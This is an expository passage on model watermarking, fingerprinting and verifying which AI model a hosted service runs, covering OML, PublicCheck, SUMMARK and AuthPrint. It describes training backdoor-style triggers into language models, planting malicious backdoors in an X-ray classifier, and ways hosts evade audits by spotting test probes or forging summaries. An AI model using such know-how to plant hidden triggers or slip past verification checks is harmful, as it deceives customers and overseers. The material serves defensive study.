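A dishonest seller can pass off a cheap model as a famous one, which cheats customers and damages the famous model's reputation. The seller can also sell a famous model under a new name, which takes credit and income from its developer. *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes both as things an intermediary might do with a developer's API.

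A *trigger* can help with both. It is an input that makes the developer's model, or the service around it, give a recognisable response that nobody else's would. If a chatbot is said to use model A but gives ordinary answers to A's triggers, it may be using something else. If it is said to use its seller's own model B but gives A's response to those triggers, it is using A.

A response that only A could give is much stronger evidence than a failed trigger. Such a response is hard to explain any other way, whereas a hidden system prompt can make a trigger fail even when A is answering. The response still does not prove theft, since the seller may have a licence.

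Zhao and colleagues put their mark in the service rather than the model. The developer's API checks each prompt for a *message authentication code*, a short string that only someone with the secret key can compute. When the code is valid, the API adds ownership information to the answer. All other prompts go to the model as usual, so the mark cannot make the model worse. But the mark is not in the weights, so a thief who copies them does not copy the mark. A thief can also avoid text watermarks that nudge the model towards a secret list of words as it picks each token, because whoever runs the weights controls how the tokens are picked.

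A developer could put one mark in the API and another in the weights. If a suspect service responds to both, it is probably passing its customers' prompts to the developer's own API, and the developer should look for the account it uses. If the service responds only to the mark in the weights, someone is probably running a copy elsewhere.

### Training a mark into the weights

To mark the weights themselves, the developer writes secret pairs of *keys* (test inputs) and responses, and trains the model to answer each key with its response. Researchers call these pairs backdoor watermarks, trigger sets or fingerprints. All three terms refer to ownership fingerprints, unlike integrity fingerprints, which detect tampering.

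Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, train the model $M$ to keep the following total as small as possible:

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{task}}(M)+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(M(k_i),r_i\big)+\lambda_3 R(M)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures the model's errors on ordinary work. The middle term is the average error on the $n$ secret pairs, where $k_i$ is a key, $r_i$ its response and $\ell$ the size of the error. $R$ is a penalty for losing what the model had already learned. The three values of $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. $\lambda_2$ must be large enough for the model to learn the pairs, but not so large that the model gets worse at everything else.

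Good pairs of keys and responses are hard to choose. Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath (2025), in *Training AI to be Loyal*, want keys that look like ordinary questions, because a host can spot and block random strings of characters, and responses that no other model would give. Pairing ordinary English phrases at random meets both conditions, but training on these pairs pushes the model far from its usual behaviour, and its general performance declines after a few hundred pairs.

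Their solution, *perinucleus sampling*, is to choose a response just outside the model's most likely ones. For the key "For a day at the beach I always pack a", the most likely responses might be "towel", "hat" or "book". "Piano" would be unique, but the model would have to change a lot to learn it. "Kettle" is still unusual and requires less change, though another model is somewhat more likely to produce "kettle" than "piano" by chance.

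Oh and colleagues say that this lets them insert tens of thousands of pairs, compared with at most about 100 using earlier techniques. Cheng and colleagues give a lower figure, about 1,000 pairs in a model with 7 billion weights before its accuracy drops noticeably. Neither figure is an independent measurement, because the two papers share authors and Sentient, the organisation behind both, runs the platform that would use the pairs.

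Fine-tuning a marked model erases some of the pairs, even if the host doesn't intend it. In Oh and colleagues' test, about 4,000 perinucleus pairs survived fine-tuning, compared with fewer than 100 pairs made of random English phrases. Cheng and colleagues found that roughly half or more of the pairs survived in models carrying up to 2,000. Two older methods did about as well in an outside comparison by Xu and Sheng (2026), *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*. Across 48 models altered in various ways, the two methods got the secret answer 52.1% and 58.3% of the time.

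These figures all assume that whoever alters the model does not know the keys. A host that learns a key can train the model to stop responding to it, and testing a suspect service with a key reveals that key. Oh and colleagues therefore use each key once. Hosts may also add text to every prompt, or work together to find and remove the marks. Oh and colleagues say they have defences against both.

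Distillation probably removes trigger marks altogether, because a distiller who does not know the keys will not include them in the queries sent to the model. Triggers therefore work well for tracing copied weights but poorly for the imitation campaigns described in the previous section.

### How many matches are enough

Suppose an owner fixed 20 secret pairs before releasing a model, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching any one of them. The owner tests a suspect and gets five matches. If the pairs are independent, the number of matches $X$ that an unrelated model would produce follows a binomial distribution:

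$$P(X\ge 5)=\sum_{j=5}^{20}\binom{20}{j}(0.001)^j(0.999)^{20-j}\approx 1.5\times 10^{-11}$$

That is about 1.5 in 100 billion. Almost all of it comes from the first term. There are 15,504 ways to choose five pairs out of 20, and the chance of matching any particular five is about one in a million billion.

The result depends heavily on the 1 in 1,000 figure. An image classifier has only a few possible labels, so two unrelated classifiers often agree by chance. *Preventing Watermark Forging Attacks in a MLaaS Environment* (Lounici, Njeh and colleagues, 2021), which uses the same binomial calculation, gives an example in which two models agree on 20% of random inputs. At that rate, an unrelated model would match five or more of the 20 pairs 37% of the time. An owner who claims 1 in 1,000 should have to show it by testing the pairs on unrelated models. It takes about 3,000 tests without a match,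 such as all 20 pairs on 150 models, to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher.

The calculation also assumes that the matches are independent. If all 20 responses follow one pattern, a model that has picked up the pattern by chance will match all of them, and the true chance of a false accusation is closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100 billion. The calculation also fails if the owner chose the pairs after seeing the suspect's answers. Someone who tries 5,000 candidate pairs on an unrelated model should expect five matches by chance, and can then present those five with 15 failures as if only 20 pairs had been tried.

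Whether the test catches a real copy depends on how many pairs survive the thief's changes. If each pair has a 50% chance of surviving, a copy has a 99.4% chance of matching at least five of the 20. If each has a 10% chance, that falls to 4%. The owner could then accept three matches as proof, which raises the chance of catching the copy to 32% and the chance of accusing an unrelated model to still only about one in a million. An owner who expects heavy fine-tuning should therefore choose the lower cut-off or, better, start with more pairs.

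### Fingerprints that nobody inserted

An owner who forgot to mark a model, or whose marks can no longer be detected, can look for a *natural fingerprint*, a feature that the model acquired in ordinary training and that its copies inherit. Some can be detected from outside the model, such as its answers to the 96 one-word questions that Parikh put to hosted models, or the space that its logits occupy. Xu and Sheng take theirs from the model's internal response to requests that it should refuse.

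They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, and record the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, layer by layer. For layer $\ell$, let $\mu_\ell^{(h)}$ be the average over the harmful prompts and $\mu_\ell^{(s)}$ the average over the harmless ones. The *refusal vector* is the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

$$r_\ell=\frac{\mu_\ell^{(h)}-\mu_\ell^{(s)}}{\lVert\mu_\ell^{(h)}-\mu_\ell^{(s)}\rVert}$$

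They average these vectors over the middle layers and scale the result to length 1 again to get the model's fingerprint. To compare two models, they take the *cosine similarity* of their fingerprints, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

With only two numbers in each hidden state, the averages might be (3, 5) for harmful prompts and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives the fingerprint (0.6, 0.8). A suspect model with the fingerprint (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so it appears related. One with (−0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0 and appears unrelated. Real fingerprints have thousands of entries, so two unrelated ones are very unlikely to be this similar by chance.

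Xu and Sheng measured how far the fingerprint moves under different changes to a model, such as adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on top of the model), merging (combining the weights of several models into one) and pruning (deleting weights).

| Suspect model | Cosine similarity | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 0.97–0.99 | its base model |
| With an adapter | 0.80–0.96 | its base model |
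| Fine-tuned | 0.68–0.93 | its base model |
| Merged | 0.67–0.79 | its base model |
| With its refusals broken | about 0.5 | its base model |
| Distilled | 0.33–0.63 | other Llama derivatives |
| Pruned | 0.29–0.34 | other Llama derivatives |
| Independently trained | below 0.1 | each other |

They suggest treating anything above 0.2 as related. That threshold gave no false matches, but they tested it on only eight unrelated models. Eight models make 28 pairs, and even if all 28 were independent, zero false matches would be compatible with a false positive rate as high as 10%. They also seem to have chosen 0.2 after seeing where the gap between related and unrelated models was, and the pruned model came uncomfortably close to that threshold.

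The model in the distillation row is DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight version of Llama. DeepSeek took Llama's weights and trained them further on answers from its own larger model. The fingerprint therefore detected Llama, the model that DeepSeek started from. The test does not show whether the fingerprint could also detect the larger model that supplied the answers, which is what Anthropic or OpenAI would want to know about a suspected distiller.

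A *lineage test* goes further by trying to identify which known model a suspect model descends from. Xu and Sheng compared 76 derivatives with six base models, and the closest match was the true parent every time. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. The true parent was always among the six, the derivatives were popular models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and most of their makers had no reason to hide the models' origins.

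Similarity scores also have no direction, so they cannot show which of two models came first. A quantised Llama and a Llama with an adapter scored 0.95 against each other, although neither was derived from the other. Mistral had built Miqu from Llama 2, so a lineage test might well have traced it to Meta's model. Mistral would have needed its own watermark or records to show that this particular descendant was Mistral's.

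The other difficulty is access, because Xu and Sheng's method needs the suspect model's hidden states. It works on a leaked file that anyone can download but not on a copy behind an API, where the owner needs a court order or a cooperative host. An owner might first use triggers through the API to find a suspect and justify an inspection. A validator could then compare the weights or hidden states under a confidentiality agreement.

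### False claims of ownership

An ownership test can also be used for theft. A false claimant needs only a set of triggers to which the suspect model responds, even if they did not train it. They can, for example, query the model first, collect some unusual answers and present them as secret pairs.

A dated commitment prevents this. Before release, the owner publishes a hash of each pair combined with random characters, so that nobody can guess the pair from the hash. In a dispute, the owner reveals the pairs, and anyone can check that they match the hashes and so are at least as old as the commitment. Because each pair has its own hash, the owner can reveal a few and keep the rest secret for later disputes.

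But registration dates do not help against a false claimant who plans ahead. In what Lounici and colleagues call a *registration attack*, the false claimant registers a model on a hosting platform with a trigger set made partly of ordinary, correctly labelled data. An honest developer later registers a good model, which gets those inputs right because they are labelled correctly. The false claimant can then use the matches and the earlier registration date to claim the honest developer's model.

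The arbiter therefore has to check that the triggers are unusual as well as old. In Lounici and colleagues' design, the platform keeps a *baseline* model without a watermark. When someone registers a new model, the platform measures how often the new model agrees with the baseline on the proposed triggers and on random inputs, then divides the first rate by the second. If they agree on 40% of the triggers but only 20% of random inputs, the ratio is 2, which suggests that the triggers include questions any competent model would answer the same way. The platform rejects the registration if the ratio is above a set limit.

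Lounici and colleagues report that, in tests on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, comparison with the baseline stopped both this attack and a second one designed to evade the check. They assume that all unrelated models agree with each other about equally often on random inputs, in which case one baseline is enough. I would not apply that assumption to language models, which improve quickly and share much of their training data.

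A false claimant could register hard questions with correct answers that an old baseline gets wrong but later models get right. To guard against this, an arbiter would need several baselines about as capable as the suspect. The arbiter could also draw the responses at random, so the claimant could not choose convenient ones.

Proving a mark usually means revealing it, and the same design deals with this problem. The platform holds the trigger set in *escrow*, meaning it stores the triggers but cannot read them. Cryptographic methods let it run a model on the hidden triggers and see only the outputs. If the owner suspects another model on the platform, the platform runs that model on the stored triggers and removes it if the number of matches exceeds the binomial threshold. The triggers stay hidden, so the owner can use them again. This works only for models on the platform, because an outside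 host has to receive the triggers in readable form to run its model on them.

Registration order can also mislead when the real owner never registered. A thief could add a second mark to a stolen model and register it first, and the stolen copy would then respond to both parties' triggers. The arbiter should ask each side for its earliest copy. The owner's original responds only to the owner's triggers, but the thief's earliest copy also responds to them, unless the thief removed the owner's mark. Training records would also help identify the owner.

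### Licensing a marked model: the OML protocol

Most of these methods start after someone has misused a model. OML, short for "open, monetizable and loyal", is an attempt to build the checking into the licence. Cheng and colleagues want developers to be able to release weights for others to run on their own machines and still be paid for each use.

A host that can read the code can delete a software check that makes the model answer only queries with a valid permission. Stronger versions would build the check into the model's calculations or run the model on encrypted data, though Cheng and colleagues say that encrypted computation is often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. They also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries, since such an attacker can rebuild the model from its answers.

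The version they propose for use now, OML 1.0, therefore lets a host cheat and tries to catch it afterwards. Oh and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The host signs a licence, puts up money as collateral, and downloads a copy of the model with secret pairs trained into it.
2. For each customer's query, the host asks the platform for permission. The platform records the use for billing and returns a signed permission string.
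3. The host runs the model and sends the customer the answer.
4. A *prover*, posing as an ordinary customer, sends the host one of the secret keys and passes the answer to the platform.
5. If the host has a permission string for that query, it has reported the use and nothing happens. If it has none and the answer matches the secret response, the host has used the model without reporting it, and loses money.

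A mismatched answer leads to no penalty, because the host may have been running another model. The permission string protects an honest host by letting it show that it paid for the query.

If a host skips the permission step for a fraction $\alpha$ of its queries, chosen at random, then $n$ test queries catch it with probability

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

A host that hides 10% of its traffic has an 88% chance of being caught within 20 tests and a 99% chance within 44. If it hides only 1%, the platform needs 459 tests to reach 99%. These figures assume that every secret pair still works. If fine-tuning has erased half of them, the platform needs 919 tests for the same chance of catching a host that hides 1%. Each test uses up a pair, so that would take almost all of the 1,000 or so that Cheng and colleagues could insert without harming the model.

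The deterrent also depends on the size of the collateral, since a host may accept a small chance of losing a small sum. The tests have to look like real traffic, because a host that can recognise them will ask permission for the tests and hide its other queries.

Customers also have a reason to be wary. In Oh and colleagues' description, the host sends every query to the platform, so a hospital that runs the model locally to keep patient data private would lose that privacy. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the platform can instead receive a commitment to the query, which is enough to count uses and match permissions to tests.

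A dishonest platform is harder to guard against. The platform collects the fees, knows the secret pairs and, through verifiers who are part of it, decides whether a host has broken the licence. It could take a secret key, claim that the host answered it without permission, and supply the matching response itself. The host would have no permission string to show, because it never received the query. Signed responses of the kind *AEX* proposes would help, since the platform would have to produce an answer bearing the host's signature. An independent validator could also hold the pairs and send the tests.

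OML 1.0 works best on hosts that have signed the licence and have money at stake, unlike someone who downloads a leaked copy from a forum. The owner may still be able to use the secret pairs to show whose model it is and, if each licensee received different pairs, which one leaked it. But the owner would then have to go to court or persuade the new host to remove the model.

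## How developer, host and validator divide the work

OML gives one platform several jobs, so everyone else has to trust it. Separating these jobs limits the harm any one party can do, but the parties then depend on each other. The validator needs a genuine copy of the model to compare against, the host needs to know in advance what counts as failing, and the customer needs a test that doesn't require trusting the host.

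PublicCheck, which Wang and colleagues built in 2022, checks image classifiers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes SUMMARK, a design for language models. Both designs fit a five-step protocol: registration, enrolment, deployment, testing and verdict.

### From registration to verdict

Suppose a small company trains a model that reads chest X-rays, a cloud company runs it, and hospitals pay for each reading. At registration, the developer states exactly which model it is offering. It can do this by publishing the model's name, the settings a host may use and a hash of the weights. The hash can be public because it reveals nothing useful about the weights. The developer then sends the weights privately to the host, which computes its own hash of the file. If someone altered the file on the way, the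 two hashes will differ. But the hash cannot show that the developer registered the model it had advertised, and it will not reveal tampering if an attacker can change the published value too. PublicCheck and SUMMARK leave out this step and assume that the validator's copy is genuine.

At enrolment, the validator prepares its tests. In PublicCheck, the developer sends the verification server the licensed model and some encrypted sample data that resembles the training data. The developer sends the decryption key to the broker that sells the service, so the server cannot read the data until the broker provides the key. The broker never receives the data. Once the broker starts the process, the server makes a large pool of test pairs, each a picture and the label the genuine model gives it. The server chooses pictures whose labels are likely to change if the model is slightly altered.

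The server needs only the model's answers to make the pairs, so a cautious developer could send a sealed program and keep the weights unreadable. Wang and colleagues say in one passage that the server makes the pairs and in another that the broker does. The server is the better choice, because the broker earns money from the service and could pass the expected labels to the host.

SUMMARK's enrolment changes what the host will run. SUMMARK puts its signal in the summary of hidden reasoning that some services show alongside the answer. The validator, which has access to a trusted copy of each model, uses a secret key to pick a different list of vocabulary tokens for each one. It then trains an adapter that makes the model use these tokens more often in its summaries. It also measures how often genuine summaries use them and sets a pass mark.

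The host takes control of the model at deployment. Wang and colleagues say someone could tamper with it on its way to the host, in storage, or while it is answering requests. The tampering could come from an intruder or the host itself, and a customer would not see it in any of these cases.

SUMMARK requires the host to switch on the validator's adapter whenever it writes a summary. Zhang and colleagues assume that the host can use the adapter but cannot copy it or learn the key or the token lists. They suggest that the validator could run the adapter on its own machines or put it in a protected program on the host's. The design depends on one of these options working, but they build neither. If the validator ran the adapter itself, it would also have to run the model that the adapter modifies and receive the text being summarised, which could include the customer's private question.

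To test a host with PublicCheck, a hospital would buy a few test pictures and their expected labels from the server, send the pictures to the host as ordinary requests, and compare the labels it returns with the expected ones. The host doesn't see the expected labels, but if it could recognise a test picture, it could use the genuine model for that request and a cheaper one for everything else.

A customer could also leak its pairs to the host. PublicCheck therefore gives each user single-use pairs that expire, and Wang and colleagues suggest a daily limit, such as ten tests per client. To simulate a large leak, they trained an altered model on up to 2,000 leaked pairs per class. This compromised fewer than 2% of new test pairs. They did not consider attackers who flood the server with requests for pairs or interfere with the delivery of keys.

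In SUMMARK, the validator receives a summary that the host has already sent to a customer, along with the name of the model that the host claims to have used. There are no separate test questions, and the validator might check any summary, so a host cannot behave well only during tests. But a reseller that rewrites summaries in its own style before the validator receives them would remove some of the listed tokens, which could make an honest host fail.

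In PublicCheck, the customer decides whether the model has changed, and a single unexpected label means that it has. In SUMMARK, the validator decides, because nobody else has the key. Neither method shows who changed the model, so a hospital that gets an unexpected label cannot tell whether the host compressed the model, an intruder altered it, or the developer sent the host and the validator different versions.

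A dishonest hospital could also falsely claim that the host returned a wrong label, to avoid paying. If the host signed each response, as in the *AEX* proposal, others could check what it sent.

### Private and public verification

Wang and colleagues call a check *private* if it assumes that the party offering it is honest, and if only trusted insiders, such as a developer with white-box access, can use it. For example, the host could publish a hash of the weights it says it is serving, and the developer could compare it with its own. But the host calculates this hash itself, so it could publish the hash of the genuine file and answer the hospitals from a different one. The developer would not detect the switch, because the two hashes would match.

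*Public verification* lets any user, including a customer, a broker or the developer, run the check through the ordinary API. Users compare the answers themselves, so they do not have to rely on the host's word. The developer does not have to run a checking service.

The tests still have to stay secret until someone uses them. The host can read the deployed model's weights and retrain it, so it could train an altered model to pass any test it knew in advance. Users no longer rely on the host's word, but they have to trust the verification server to supply the right labels and keep them from the host.

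SUMMARK falls between private and public verification. A customer can ask for a check without the host's permission, but only the validator can run it, and the customer has to accept the result. Publishing the key would let everyone check, but a dishonest host could then learn which tokens to use.

### What each party needs to verify

A customer mainly wants to know which model is answering, but the other parties also have something to lose.

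| Party | What it must be able to verify | What it can use | Who could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The deployed model is intact | Secret tests sent as an ordinary customer | A host that recognises the tests |
| Developer | The host keeps to the licence | Usage records, inspections and ownership fingerprints | A host that hides some of its use |
| Host | It received the genuine model | The registered hash | Anyone who can change the register |
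| Host | It will not face a false accusation | An agreed pass mark, a list of permitted settings and signed responses | A careless or dishonest validator or customer |
| Customer | The model it paid for is answering | Test pairs, or checks on the answers it receives | A dishonest host or reseller |
| Validator | Its reference model is authentic | The registered hash, and a comparison with the host's copy | A developer that supplies a false reference |

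PublicCheck and SUMMARK do little to help the developer enforce its licence. A host could run the genuine model for its declared customers and secretly run a second copy for others. Every authenticity check would pass, so the developer would need the records and ownership methods described in the previous section.

PublicCheck also leaves the host little room for error, because a single unexpected label means the host fails. Many of the test pictures lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small rounding difference is most likely to change the label. Wang and colleagues report a false positive rate of zero, but a host should still want to see that result repeated on its own hardware and software before it signs a contract that includes this rule.

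SUMMARK's pass marks allow a false positive rate of 1%. That sounds strict, but a validator that checked 1,000 summaries from an honest host would expect about ten to fail. The contract should therefore require several failures before anyone accuses the host. Suppose the validator checks 50 summaries and makes an accusation if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of accusing an honest host is

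$$1-\sum_{j=0}^{3}\binom{50}{j}(0.01)^j(0.99)^{50-j}\approx 0.0016$$

or about one in 600. A host that uses a cheaper model for a fifth of its requests would probably still be in trouble. If 95% of the cheaper model's summaries fail, the validator has about a 99% chance of seeing at least four failures.

Failures may not be independent, though. If the host adds a system prompt that makes every summary shorter or more formal, the genuine model could fail repeatedly. The validator should therefore set the pass mark using summaries from every configuration the contract permits.

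### When the host cheats

A host's simplest motive for altering a model is to save money. Wang and colleagues pruned 15% to 24% of the weights in their image classifiers and retrained the rest, which changed each model's accuracy by less than 2%. A customer that tracked only accuracy would be unlikely to notice, and the host could save a little money on every request.

A *backdoor* is more dangerous. It works like the triggers that owners train into their models, but it serves an attacker. For example, a small mark in the corner of an X-ray could make the model report a healthy lung. The three backdoor attacks in Wang and colleagues' experiments each worked more than 95% of the time. Hospitals would be unlikely to find such a backdoor from routine scans, because the model can behave normally when the mark is absent. The host's management could plant the backdoor, as could an employee or an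 intruder with access to the weights.

A host can overbill without changing the model, so a check on the model's identity would not detect it. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that hidden reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. The host can add a good deal to a bill by reporting hidden tokens that it never used.

A host could also use a cheap model for the reasoning and the answer, and the promised model, with the validator's adapter, only for SUMMARK's summary. The summary would probably still pass the validator's check. Suppose a request takes 5,400 tokens of reasoning and answer and 100 tokens of summary, and that the promised model costs $10 per million tokens to run and the cheap one $1. An honest host would spend 5.5 cents and the cheating host 0.64 cents, ignoring the cost of having the promised model read the text it summarises.

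Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test certifies the summary, not the answer, if the host can produce the two separately. Certifying the answer as well would require a technical link between the two, or evidence from the host's machines about what they ran. Without either, a customer should treat a pass as evidence about the summary only.

### When the developer cheats

All these checks treat the developer's model as the standard. This works if the developer wants customers to receive the model it trained. But a developer may promise a regulator or data supplier that it will deploy one model and then deploy another, perhaps to save money after passing an audit or to use a version that would have failed it.

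*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would license training data to AI companies in return for a share of their revenue. It addresses the risk that a company could agree to use only the trust's data, train a model that passed inspection, and then secretly train it further on other data. The trust would therefore have to check the deployed model as well as the training.

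The proposed solution makes the *compute provider*, which rents out the machines, responsible for checking the model. After inspecting the training, the trust sends the compute provider a hash of the final weights. When the developer sets up its service, the compute provider hashes the weights the developer supplies. If the two hashes differ, the provider refuses to deploy the model and tells the trust, which can start regulatory action.

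This reverses the roles in PublicCheck, where the company that owns the machines is the main suspect. The change is reasonable because a compute provider gains little directly when a developer breaks a promise about data. But the provider does earn money from the developer's business, and Chan and colleagues have to assume it is trustworthy.

Checking the weights only when the service starts would not be enough, because the developer could load different ones later. The compute provider would have to check every new set of weights and prevent the developer from bypassing the check. Every legitimate change, such as quantising the model, would also need its own registered hash.

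The compute provider cannot help if the developer owns the machines. Chan and colleagues suggest that if the trust holds a copy of the verified weights, it could send secret, unusual inputs to both that copy and the public service. It would then compare the log-probabilities, allowing for small differences. Developers that add noise or watermarks to their outputs would have to tell the trust how they do it. Chan and colleagues say the trust can do little if only the developer has the final weights.

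Yao and Juarez's *AuthPrint* offers a partial answer for image generators, without requiring the model's weights. It considers a company that passes an audit and then switches to a cheaper model with worse output. During certification, the company lets a validator send many queries and must answer them all with the same model. The validator secretly chooses some positions in the image, then trains a separate network to predict the colour values at those positions from the images it receives. The network learns how the certified model's pixels tend to relate to one another, and these relationships differ slightly in images from another model.

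After deployment, a user can submit any image from the service to the validator. If $l$ is the number of secret positions, $f_j$ the actual value at position $j$ and $r_j$ the network's prediction, the validator calculates the average squared error:

$$e=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}(r_j-f_j)^2$$

It accepts the image as genuine if $e$ is below a threshold that the company and the validator agreed in advance. Suppose the image has values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1 at four secret positions, and the network predicts 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The error is 0.01/4, or 0.0025, so the image passes if the threshold is 0.005. An image from another model might have the values 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1 at the same positions. If the network makes the same predictions, the error is 0.06/4, or 0.015, and the image fails.

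The company may know how the method works and has full access to its own model, but does not know the positions or the network. The validator returns only a yes or no, which makes the secret harder to work out from repeated queries. Yao and Juarez report that keeping the detector secret reduced successful forgeries from 100% to zero in their tests. They assume a forger will not spend more than it would cost to run the certified model, which makes sense for a company trying to save money but not for one with another motive.

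The method detected substitutes more reliably for StyleGAN2, an older type of image generator, than for Stable Diffusion. Yao and Juarez attribute the difference mainly to having less training data for Stable Diffusion, because each image took about 50 times as long to generate. They measured performance at a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine images. One genuine image in 20 therefore fails, so a single failure should not be enough to accuse a company of substitution.

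AuthPrint also cannot show that the certified model was the right one, because it compares later images with those the company supplied during certification. The auditor therefore has to run its quality and safety tests on the same model that produced those images. Otherwise, the company could show one model to the auditor and another to the validator.

### Whose cooperation a check needs

Stronger methods exist, but customers cannot start using them by themselves. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of hosted language models and assessed 50 defences. Twenty of these protect against a dishonest or prying provider (the party that runs the service), and ten of those rely on cryptography or special hardware. None of the ten works without the provider's cooperation, because the provider has to run the cryptographic protocol or switch on the hardware protection.

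Not all ten methods check which model is answering. Eight are cryptographic protocols that let a customer use a model without revealing the input, and only two of them have worked on a model with at least 7 billion weights. The ninth uses graphics chips that protect a computation from the machine's owner. Only the tenth, zkLLM, which produces a mathematical proof that the model ran correctly, is in the group that Zhou and colleagues classify as checks on the service.

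Customers can use six of the 20 defences on their own. Five of these hide or disguise sensitive parts of a prompt, which protects the customer's data but does not identify the model. The sixth, model equality testing, compares a service's answers with those of a reference copy. It needs the reference weights to check the model's identity, and it cannot check the bill. Zhou and colleagues had a second person independently rate a quarter of the studies, and who could deploy a defence was among the questions on which the two raters agreed least. The count of six could therefore be five or seven under slightly different rules, but it is hard to see how a customer could run a protocol on the host's machines without the host's cooperation.

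The review covers language models and does not include PublicCheck. PublicCheck shows that a customer can sometimes do without the host's help if the developer cooperates by supplying the model that the validator uses to prepare its tests. Model equality testing works similarly when a developer has published its model's weights. SUMMARK needs the host to run the adapter, and Zhang and colleagues intend it for audits that the host has agreed to take part in.

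Customers are in the weakest position when a developer hosts its own model and keeps the weights secret. Only the developer can then provide the service or a trustworthy reference to check it against. An outsider can look for changes over time but cannot independently establish which model was being served at the start. Chan and colleagues could not solve this problem.

Regulation has not yet filled this gap. Zhou and colleagues examined seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. None required that customers be able to verify which model had processed a request or how many tokens they should pay for.

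When another company hosts a model, the developer can deal with much of this in the licence. It can refuse to supply the weights unless the host accepts secret tests, signs its responses and switches on any hardware protection its machines have. Most customers of a model hosted by its developer lack this bargaining power, though a government department or a large company could make independent checks a condition of buying.

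## What the validator is trusted with and how that trust can fail

A customer who relies on an independent check has to trust the validator instead of the host. The validator may hold the model's weights, some of its training data, the secret tests and the expected answers, and one bad verdict can make a host lose its customers. Most verification designs assume that the validator is honest and keeps its secrets safe. In PublicCheck, Wang and colleagues assign verification to an "independent secure verification server (i.e., a trusted third party)". For SUMMARK, Zhang and colleagues assume that "the auditor's key store is not compromised and the provisioning channel is authenticated". The provisioning channel is the route by which the host gets to use the validator's adapter. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) study hosts that try to recognise secret test pictures,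 but exclude those that "collude with the trusted verifier or compromise the stored secret fingerprints".

These are fair assumptions for researchers measuring how well a test detects tampering. But a company signing a contract needs to know what happens if one of them is false, and what happens when the developer updates the model, which none of them covers.

### A second copy to steal

A developer that sends its weights to a validator creates another copy that could be stolen. If each organisation with a copy has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy is lost is about 4% with one host and one validator. With three more validators, it is almost 10%.

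One remedy is for the validator to enrol the model without holding it. PublicCheck's server needs only the model's answers, so the developer could keep the weights and answer the server's queries, which would make it safer from the validator. But a validator that cannot read the file cannot hash it either, so it cannot confirm that the model answering its queries is the registered one. This leaves it more exposed to a dishonest developer.

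A sealed environment avoids some of this. The validator visits the developer, hashes the weights on a machine with no network connection, prepares its tests there and leaves with only the tests and the hash. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, similarly lets a developer restrict safety auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to review material on its premises. For a model check, the validator would also need assurance that the developer had not rigged the machine. It would have to return for every update, and it would have no copy of the weights to consult if someone later disputed a verdict.

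PublicCheck's server also receives sample data, which for a chest X-ray model would probably mean patients' scans, so a validator can lose this data as well as the weights. Wang and colleagues normally used 20% of the training data for the program that generates test pictures. They got similar detection rates with 5% or 10%, but the pictures were of lower quality, which might make them easier for a host to spot. For some subjects, such as faces, the server could use public pictures instead.

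SUMMARK uses a single key to produce the token lists for every enrolled model, so a thief who gets the key can forge the signal for all of them. Separate keys would limit the damage, but after a theft the validator would still have to draw up new lists, train new adapters and set new pass marks. This would take fairly little computation for the models Zhang and colleagues tested, which had at most 7 billion weights and needed one pass through about 4,000 examples each. It would probably take much more for a large commercial model.

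### Tests the host has already seen

Hoque and colleagues consider a host that keeps a copy of the original model after altering the one it serves. If such a host obtains the test list, it can send only the listed requests to the original, without retraining anything.

Single-use tests make a leak less useful, but the validator has to keep producing them. A PublicCheck test takes about seven pictures, so 1,000 hospitals each running one test a day would use about 2.6 million pictures a year. The validator would need continued access to the genuine model to label them, so the developer could not reduce the risk of theft by having the validator delete its copy after enrolment.

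Secret, disposable tests are also hard for anyone else to repeat. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the *probes*, their term for test inputs, into a public set that anyone can run and a private set that changes over time. If the host has prepared for the public probes, its answers to them will stay the same while its answers to the private ones change, and that difference is a warning. The private probes have to blend in with ordinary traffic, so the validator needs varied accounts, internet addresses, locations and patterns of use. This costs money and makes the developer more likely to mistake the validator for a distiller.

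A secret can also become less secure over time, even if nobody steals it. Zhang and colleagues simulated a host that had collected genuine SUMMARK summaries and trained a cheaper model to imitate them. For the worst combination of models, 62.9% of the forged summaries passed. A validator using this method should replace its key regularly, even if it doesn't suspect a leak.

### A dishonest validator

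A validator that works for the host can give it the tests in advance or falsely report a pass. One that works for the developer can falsely report a failure. The developer might want this because an accusation of substitution would help it end a licence early or push customers towards its own service.

Using several validators makes both kinds of collusion harder. Suppose three validators each run the 50-question test described earlier. Each would wrongly accuse an honest host about 3% of the time and catch a cheap substitute about 84% of the time. The contract could treat one accusation as enough, or require two.

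| Situation | One accusation is enough | Two accusations are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest host accused, all validators honest | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Honest host accused, one validator lying | 100% | 5.9% |
| Substitute caught, all validators honest | 99.6% | 93% |
| Substitute caught, one validator covering for the host | 97.4% | 71% |

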